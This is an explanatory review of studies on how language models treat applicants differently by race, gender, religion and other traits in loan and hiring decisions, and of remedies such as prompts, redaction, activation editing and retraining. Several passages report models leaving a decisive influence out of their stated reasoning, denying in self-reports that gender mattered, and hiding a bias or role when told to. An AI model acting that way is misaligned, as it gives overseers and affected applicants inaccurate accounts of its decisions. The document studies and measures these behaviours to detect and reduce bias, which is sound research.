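The citation rate is hard to interpret because some pairs are discordant by chance. For Claude and religion, the published gap and p-value imply about 350 discordant pairs, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If religion only ever helped minority applicants, the 130 were discordant by chance, and about as many of the 220 probably were too. That leaves about 90 pairs in which religion made the difference. Claude cited religion in about 43 of the 350 pairs (12.4%). If all 43 were among those 90, it cited religion in nearly half of the pairs where religion made the difference, well above the 30% limit. The true share could be much lower. Reporting the citation rate separately for each direction would help estimate it.

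The method also relies on a model, GPT-5-mini, to decide whether a response cites a factor. When two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand, GPT-5-mini agreed with their consensus on 84%. Its mistakes were mostly recording a mention where there was none, which leads the method to miss biases rather than report false ones. It can misjudge a remark like Grok's that an applicant's background was "irrelevant to financial underwriting", which names the attribute only to dismiss it. The exact cut-off matters less, because only 8% of the factors had citation rates between 20% and 40% in the discordant pairs.

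As a positive control, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to always approve one group of applicants, always refuse another, and hide the bias. The method caught 34 of the 40 biases planted this way. Because these biases were so extreme, the result is only weak evidence that the method can detect gaps of 3 points.

Rewriting a file to change one attribute can change other details too. The quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors, including one for school prestige that had replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a shorter degree from a community college. But a factor can pass even if a quarter of its sampled pairs are flawed. If 25% of the pairs contained an unrelated change with a 12-point effect, that alone would create a 3-point gap. The edits for race mostly changed names, which is fairly safe, though some added membership of a historically Black fraternity. One version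 of Garcia's file describes a Hindu who is active in his community, while the other describes a Christian who only attends church.

Near-duplicates inflate the count of findings. "Favors Black" and "Favors Black-sounding" names are separate entries, and Claude has four entries for gender in hiring alone. Grouping the 52 findings by model, task and subject leaves about 31. The duplicates also add to the number of tests, which makes the Bonferroni threshold stricter and real biases harder to find.

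A third of the published confidence intervals include zero, even though every finding passed a much stricter test. This is probably because the researchers used a formula for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing. For Claude and religion, they give an interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points. The paired formula from the résumé example, applied to the counts estimated above, gives about 2.2 to 5.2 points.

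### Marital status and nationality

The paper doesn't mention marital status or nationality among its candidate factors, so it offers no evidence that models ignore either. The search can find only factors that o3 proposes after reading 30 files, and an application that lists a name, age, job, city and finances does little to suggest marital status.

The closest result comes from a separate loan test of GPT-3.5-turbo. In Arabic, the model approved Latin American applicants 4.0 percentage points more often than Indian applicants and cited the difference in 6% of its responses. This is a single result from an old model, and it concerns region or culture rather than citizenship.

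A tester can add missing attributes by hand, as the researchers did when they rechecked biases from four earlier studies. Writing the edits by hand is also safer, because a model told to make an applicant "more married" might add a husband with a salary, and the two versions would then also differ in household income.

### Other comparisons of reasons and decisions

Karvonen and Marks had earlier tested the same résumés for race and gender bias, and they summarise the results in a 2025 forum post, *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*. When prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always against white and male candidates. They examined more than 1,000 responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 and found no evidence of either bias in the reasoning.

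In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a closer link between models' stated reasons and their answers. They gave BBQ questions to five small open models and had Llama 3 70B judge whether each chain of thought was biased. The questions covered 11 types of bias, including nationality and sexual orientation. For most types, biased reasoning and biased answers were positively correlated, but the correlation never reached 0.6.

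Rajwal and colleagues conclude that biased models don't always have biased thoughts. This is true, but a correlation of 0.5 between bias in the answers and bias in the chains of thought is still substantial. At that correlation, if 20% of the answers and 20% of the chains of thought are biased, 60% of the biased answers come with biased reasoning. The measure is also rough, because they counted every wrong answer as biased, even one that went against the stereotype.

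BBQ may also make the link look closer than it would be in a loan decision, because an ambiguous BBQ question gives the model little to discuss except the two people's groups. A loan file gives it many other acceptable reasons to cite for either decision.

A model's stated reasoning can affect its answer even if it leaves out something else that also affected it. When Rajwal and colleagues inserted a model's own unbiased reasoning into the prompt, its answers generally improved, and biased reasoning made them worse.

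### Asking the model whether the attribute mattered

A tester can ask the model directly whether an attribute influenced its answer, instead of searching its reasoning for a mention. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026) did this for gender. The researchers selected 3,600 dilemmas in Chinese that a DeepSeek model had written and human reviewers had accepted. In each, two people propose different courses of action, and the researchers swapped which was the man and which the woman. The model being tested chose a proposal and stated whether gender had influenced its choice directly, indirectly or not at all, or that it couldn't tell.

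Swapping the genders changed 8.1% of decisions on average across seven models. Random variation probably doesn't explain this, because most changes favoured whichever proposal came from the woman. The table shows how often a model whose decision changed reported "no influence" for at least one of the two versions.

| Model | Decisions changed by the swap | Changed pairs with a report of "no influence" |
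|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.4% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.0% | 97% |
| GLM4 9B | 5.7% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.9% | 5% |

The Llama models look more candid, but they may just choose "indirect influence" by habit. To find out, a tester needs to compare the reports from pairs that changed with those from pairs that didn't:

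value of self-reports = (share reporting influence when the decision changed) − (share reporting influence when it didn't)

If a model reports an influence in 90% of the pairs where its decision changed and in 90% of the pairs where it didn't, the difference is zero and its reports are useless. The same is true if it never reports an influence. The published rate covers only decisions that changed, so it can't show whether Llama's reports are useful.

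Liu, Yu and Liu call a report of "no influence" "bias denial". That term may be too strong, because the model sees only one version at a time and can't observe what it would have chosen in the other. Its report is a guess about its own behavior, and for most of these models the guess is poor.

### Unstated influence and concealment

All this is good evidence that a model's stated reasons can omit something that changed its decision, but much weaker evidence that the model detects the influence and hides it.

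An attribute can affect a model's decision without being part of any step in its written reasoning, so leaving it out may not be concealment. A cue can shift a borderline decision slightly, and the model can then write an ordinary argument for whichever side it leans towards. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found something similar with harmless questions. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time.

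Models also rarely mention influences less sensitive than race. Gemma 3 27B favoured formally written loan applications by 4.4 points but cited their tone in only 2.4% of the discordant pairs, which is less often than Claude cited religion. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have trouble articulating cues that the prompt doesn't state overtly.

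Grok's reasoning shows that a model can infer race from a name and write about it, but GPT-4.1 and Claude rarely did so with the same applications. Part of the reason may be that post-training taught them to avoid mentioning race without removing its influence, but nobody has tested this here.

Models can also hide an influence when told to. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo answer political questions as a Republican, and it mentioned that role in 18% of the relevant responses. When they also told it to conceal the role, mentions fell to zero, but the role still raised its rate of agreement by 23 points. The hiring and loan prompts contained no such instruction. To show concealment in those tests, researchers would need evidence, perhaps from the model's activations, that the model had treated race as a reason and then left it out of its explanation.

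## Reducing the effect and testing again

When a test finds that a model treats groups differently, the easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling it not to discriminate. A company can also delete the detail that signals a person's group from the file, or reword the question. It can do all this with a model it rents. Editing a model's activations or retraining it requires access to the model itself. Practitioners will probably try the remedies in that order, but the easy ones often fail outside the test where they seemed to work.

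### Anti-bias instructions on realistic prompts

In the mortgage test by Bowen and colleagues, telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias closed its approval gap. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions still work in prompts more like those an employer would write (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). They took about 110 real résumés from IT workers, made four versions of each with the names and pronouns of Black and white men and women, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a three-paragraph argument for neutrality that ruled out favouring any group.

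With bare prompts, the average racial gaps were 2 points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the gaps with Meta as the employer, averaged over the four warnings. The last column shows the effect of editing the activations, which was possible only for the open models.

| Model | Bare prompt | Company details added | Company details and edited activations |
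|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1, Black | 8.9, Black | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5, Black | 8.4, Black | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.1, Black | 6.6, Black | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9, Black | 11.6, Black | 0.6, white |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.7, white | 10.3, Black | 0.2, Black |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5, Black | 3.8, Black | 0.5, Black |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5, Black | 2.1, Black | 0.5, white |

Gender gaps also appeared, favouring women, but were generally smaller. No single warning was best. One warning held Mistral's racial gap to 4 points but left Gemini's at 11. Under another warning, Mistral's gap was 15.

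Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer nearly eliminated Gemini's gap and cut GPT-4o's to just under 4 points. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought Gemini's gap back to about 7 points. With that limit and one of the warnings, GPT-4o selected 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of white candidates for interviews, so white candidates had half the chance even though the gap was only about 6 points.

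It is unclear why company details have this effect. Meta's page includes praise for diversity, but deleting those passages left the gaps about the same size, and a Palantir job in Texas produced similar gaps. Part of the explanation is that the same preference changes more outcomes when decisions are close, and Mistral approved about 87% of candidates with the bare prompt but only 40% with the company details. However, if Mistral's preference had stayed the same size on the scale of z, its gap would have grown to only about 4 points, whereas it grew to 11.6.

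### Ignoring a fact and never having seen it

An instruction leaves the cue in the prompt, where it still changes the model's activations. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested how much the cue affects decisions in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, plus a blind version that left out race and gender and called the person "they". For each of the other 520 prompts, they measured how far z, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", differed from its value in the blind version.

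| Instruction | Average distance, Qwen2.5 7B | Average distance, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted version, shown after the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A shift of 1.34 would raise a borderline file's chance of approval from 50% to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 would raise it to 98%. Most files are probably not borderline, so these figures don't show how many decisions changed. They also don't measure gaps between groups. If mentioning any race made a model more likely to approve by the same amount, the results for every group would be far from the blind answer but equal to each other.

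The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people under the first three. But every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blind answers. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 on the z scale with no instruction, and women by 1.95 when asked to decide as if it didn't know.

People have a similar problem, since they can't accurately reconstruct what they would have thought before learning a fact. For a model, another, simpler explanation is that the instruction adds words about race and gender to the prompt, and those words also change the scores. Adding the same instruction to the blind file would show how much of the shift comes from the instruction alone.

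A model can do something a person can't, which is to send a prompt to a copy of itself that hasn't seen the person's race or gender. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that does this and returns the copy's answer. GPT-4.1 used the tool 24% of the time and Qwen 30% when instructed to ignore race and gender, but they almost never used it when instructed not to discriminate. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to the copy, but after the instruction to ignore them, it still revealed gender by leaving "he" or "she" in a third of its calls. Qwen did so in 78%.

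The researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves and gave each model its copy's answer to the redacted prompt. Both models nearly always adopted that answer. Their answers were then closer to the blind answers than they had been under any instruction, and no significant differences between groups remained.

That success depends on a good redaction, and a bank that has one can give the model only the redacted file. Consulting a copy makes more sense in a chat, where the assistant has already read about the user's husband or home country. It takes an extra call to the model and makes the user wait longer, but an auditor can read what the model sent to the copy and see whether the model overruled the copy's answer.

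### What redaction misses

Deleting the name and nationality from a résumé still leaves the schools, clubs, languages and hobbies. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or white men or women. The models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so from the languages alone. The models inferred gender from the hobbies and activities.

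Deleting the list of languages from a résumé can still leave clues to the applicant's background. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney that all listed English as the only language and differed only in a passage about community work and interests. Nine open models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model, when the clues were faint.

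The two studies differ on whether models act on what they infer. Tan and colleagues had models score each résumé out of 100 and counted how often each group tied for the top score. Résumés with Chinese or white markers did best, and the rates for the best and worst of the eight groups differed by about 6 percentage points on average. Because this gap can't be negative, chance alone would produce some of it, but chance doesn't explain why the ranking was broadly similar across models. Chen and Xiao found that average scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Both results could be right, because losing a single point can drop a candidate out of a tie for first place while barely changing the group's average.

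A partner's name can also remain after redaction. If someone deletes "married" from the car-loan file but leaves "Daniel and I have moved twice" in the covering letter, the model can still guess the applicant's marital status and sexual orientation. Deleting every sentence that hints at these traits also removes useful evidence, such as a candidate's experience of running a community group's budget.

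To retest after adding redaction, the tester should vary not the names but the details that remain, such as the club, the college or the covering letter, and run the complete file through the redaction step each time.

### Asking whether to approve or to reject

"Should the claim be approved?" and "Should the claim be rejected?" call for the same decision, but Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) found in *DeFrame* that the choice between them can change a model's bias. On 70 kinds of decision, Qwen2.5 7B favoured women over men by 0.09 on the scale of z with positive wording, and men over women by 0.69 with negative wording. For a borderline file, the second figure is the difference between a 50% and a 33% chance. On BBQ, the eight models' bias was about twice as high on average with negative wording.

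Their remedy, also called DeFrame, takes four calls to the model:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite wording.
3. It writes a short guideline for answering both versions consistently and without stereotypes.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

On BBQ, this cut the difference between the two wordings by 92% and the bias score by 93%. But Lim and colleagues used only the ambiguous questions, where the right answer is always "unknown", and they prompted the model to include that answer as a fallback in its guideline. The method therefore pushes the model towards the correct answer on this benchmark.

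The yes-or-no decisions are a better guide for a bank, and the results for them are weaker. For women compared with men, the difference between the wordings shrank in five models and grew in three. The average fell from 0.17 to 0.07, but almost all of the drop came from Qwen2.5 7B. Without that model, the average fell only from 0.08 to 0.07. The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

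A company can use the two wordings without adopting the whole method by asking each question in a separate conversation and sending the file to a person whenever the answers conflict. This doubles the number of calls to the model and won't catch a bias that both wordings share.

### Shifting the activations to a neutral value

Because warnings failed on realistic prompts, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. They edited the models' internal computations as the models processed each résumé, using an edit calculated from a separate set of invented decisions.

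1. At each layer, average the model's activations over prompts about white people, and again over prompts about Black people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation so that a few very large activations don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u, that tracks race.
3. Take the reading of each group's average along u, which is a weighted sum of the activations with u as the weights. The neutral value is halfway between the two readings.
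4. For every token of a new file, move the activations along u until their reading equals the neutral value:

   edited activations = original activations − (reading − neutral value) × u

5. Do the same for gender, and repeat at every layer.

Suppose the average readings are 6 for white people and 2 for Black people, so the neutral value is 4. A file with a reading of 5.5 moves down by 1.5, and one with a reading of 2.5 moves up by 1.5, so both end at 4. Nothing at right angles to u changes. Setting the reading to zero is simpler but severely damaged the Gemma 3 models.

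After the edit, average gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, including when the employer was General Motors and the quota was strict. The edit also worked on a cue it had not been fitted to. When the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni network, Mistral and Gemma 3 12B favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory by nearly 8 points. The edit cut the gap to about 2 points or less in every model. Morehouse is a men's college, so the cue isn't purely racial, but the result is good evidence that the models were acting on an inference about the candidate.

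The averages make the remedy look a little better than it is, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After editing, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one warning and men by 3.2 points under another, but its average gender gap was 0.7 points. An employer uses one prompt, so it needs the figure for that prompt. Each figure comes from about 220 pairs, and if the two members of a pair got different decisions in 8% of them, the margin of error would be nearly 4 points either way.

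Editing somewhat reduces the models' general ability. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

Reducing the effect can also change how many people get an interview. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in approval rates on realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral, where the rate for Black candidates fell from 45% to 33% and the rate for white candidates stayed at about 33%. It doesn't fit Gemma 3 12B, where the rates rose from 48% for white candidates and 59% for Black candidates to 67% for both. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust the prompt and test again.

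The main obstacle is that a company using GPT or Claude through a commercial service can't edit the model's activations, so only the provider could apply this remedy. The experiment also covered only race (Black and white candidates) and gender (men and women), so someone who wants to neutralise marital status would have to find a new direction in the activations and show that editing it works. Instead of hiding an attribute from the model, Sun and colleagues reduced biased word pairings by making a small model represent race more clearly.

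### Retraining on matched pairs

Retraining could fix the model for everyone who uses it, but ordinary post-training may make the problem worse. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that standard reinforcement learning improved a model's replies overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. The *reward model*, which scores replies during this training, gave the same reply a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man.

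The researchers, most of them at Meta, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference matters to the answer. Where it doesn't, training should make the two sets of replies equally good. Comparing their scores directly would be unfair, because the reward model itself reacts to the prompt. One of their methods therefore rewrites the replies to the man's prompt so that they refer to a woman, and scores both sets under the woman's prompt:

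difference = (average score of replies to the woman) − (average score of replies to the man, rewritten for a woman)

It makes the same comparison under the man's prompt, and training reduces the squares of both differences. Replies can still use different words, as long as they score equally well on average.

Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced the differences between groups, preserved the overall quality of replies and left the model able to adapt when race or gender was relevant. But replies can score equally well and still differ in content. If a model suggests teaching projects to Ashley and engineering projects to Anthony, and both replies are excellent, their scores will be the same and training won't correct the difference. Retrained models should therefore also be tested by comparing what their replies recommend.

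### A retest checklist

1. **Use the deployed prompt and settings.** Include the company details, the quota, the reasoning setting and any redaction step, and run the same files with and without the fix. Allow ties if the system can declare them. When Chen and Xiao forbade them, models appeared to select minority candidates at only 39% of the Anglo rate. With ties allowed, that difference disappeared, and seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

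2. **Use fresh files.** Someone who tries ten warnings on one set of résumés and keeps the best has partly selected for luck. New résumés, names and clubs give a fairer estimate. If 8% of pairs are discordant, detecting a remaining gap of 1 point takes about 6,300 pairs.

3. **Look for bias in both directions.** A fix can overshoot, as in the scholarship decision, so record which group any remaining gap favours, separately for each wording. Check the flip rate too.

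4. **Test attributes that the fix did not target.** *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that reducing one kind of bias can increase others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) offers a design to copy: measure nine attributes, train the model against gender bias alone, then measure all nine again. After fixing marital status in the car-loan test, a bank should at least rerun its tests for race, nationality and sexual orientation.

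5. **Check accuracy and approval rates.** A model that approves everyone has no gap. Repeat the positive control, for example by lowering the credit score, and confirm that approvals still fall. Where the right answers are known, compare the error rates for each group before and after the fix.

6. **Repeat the test after every change to the model or the prompt.** A gap of zero may not last, since Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found that models with no racial gap in mortgage decisions still represented race internally, and that a reworded prompt or a little extra training could make it affect the decisions. Keep one set of files unchanged to compare versions, and add a new set each time in case the fix works only on the old one.
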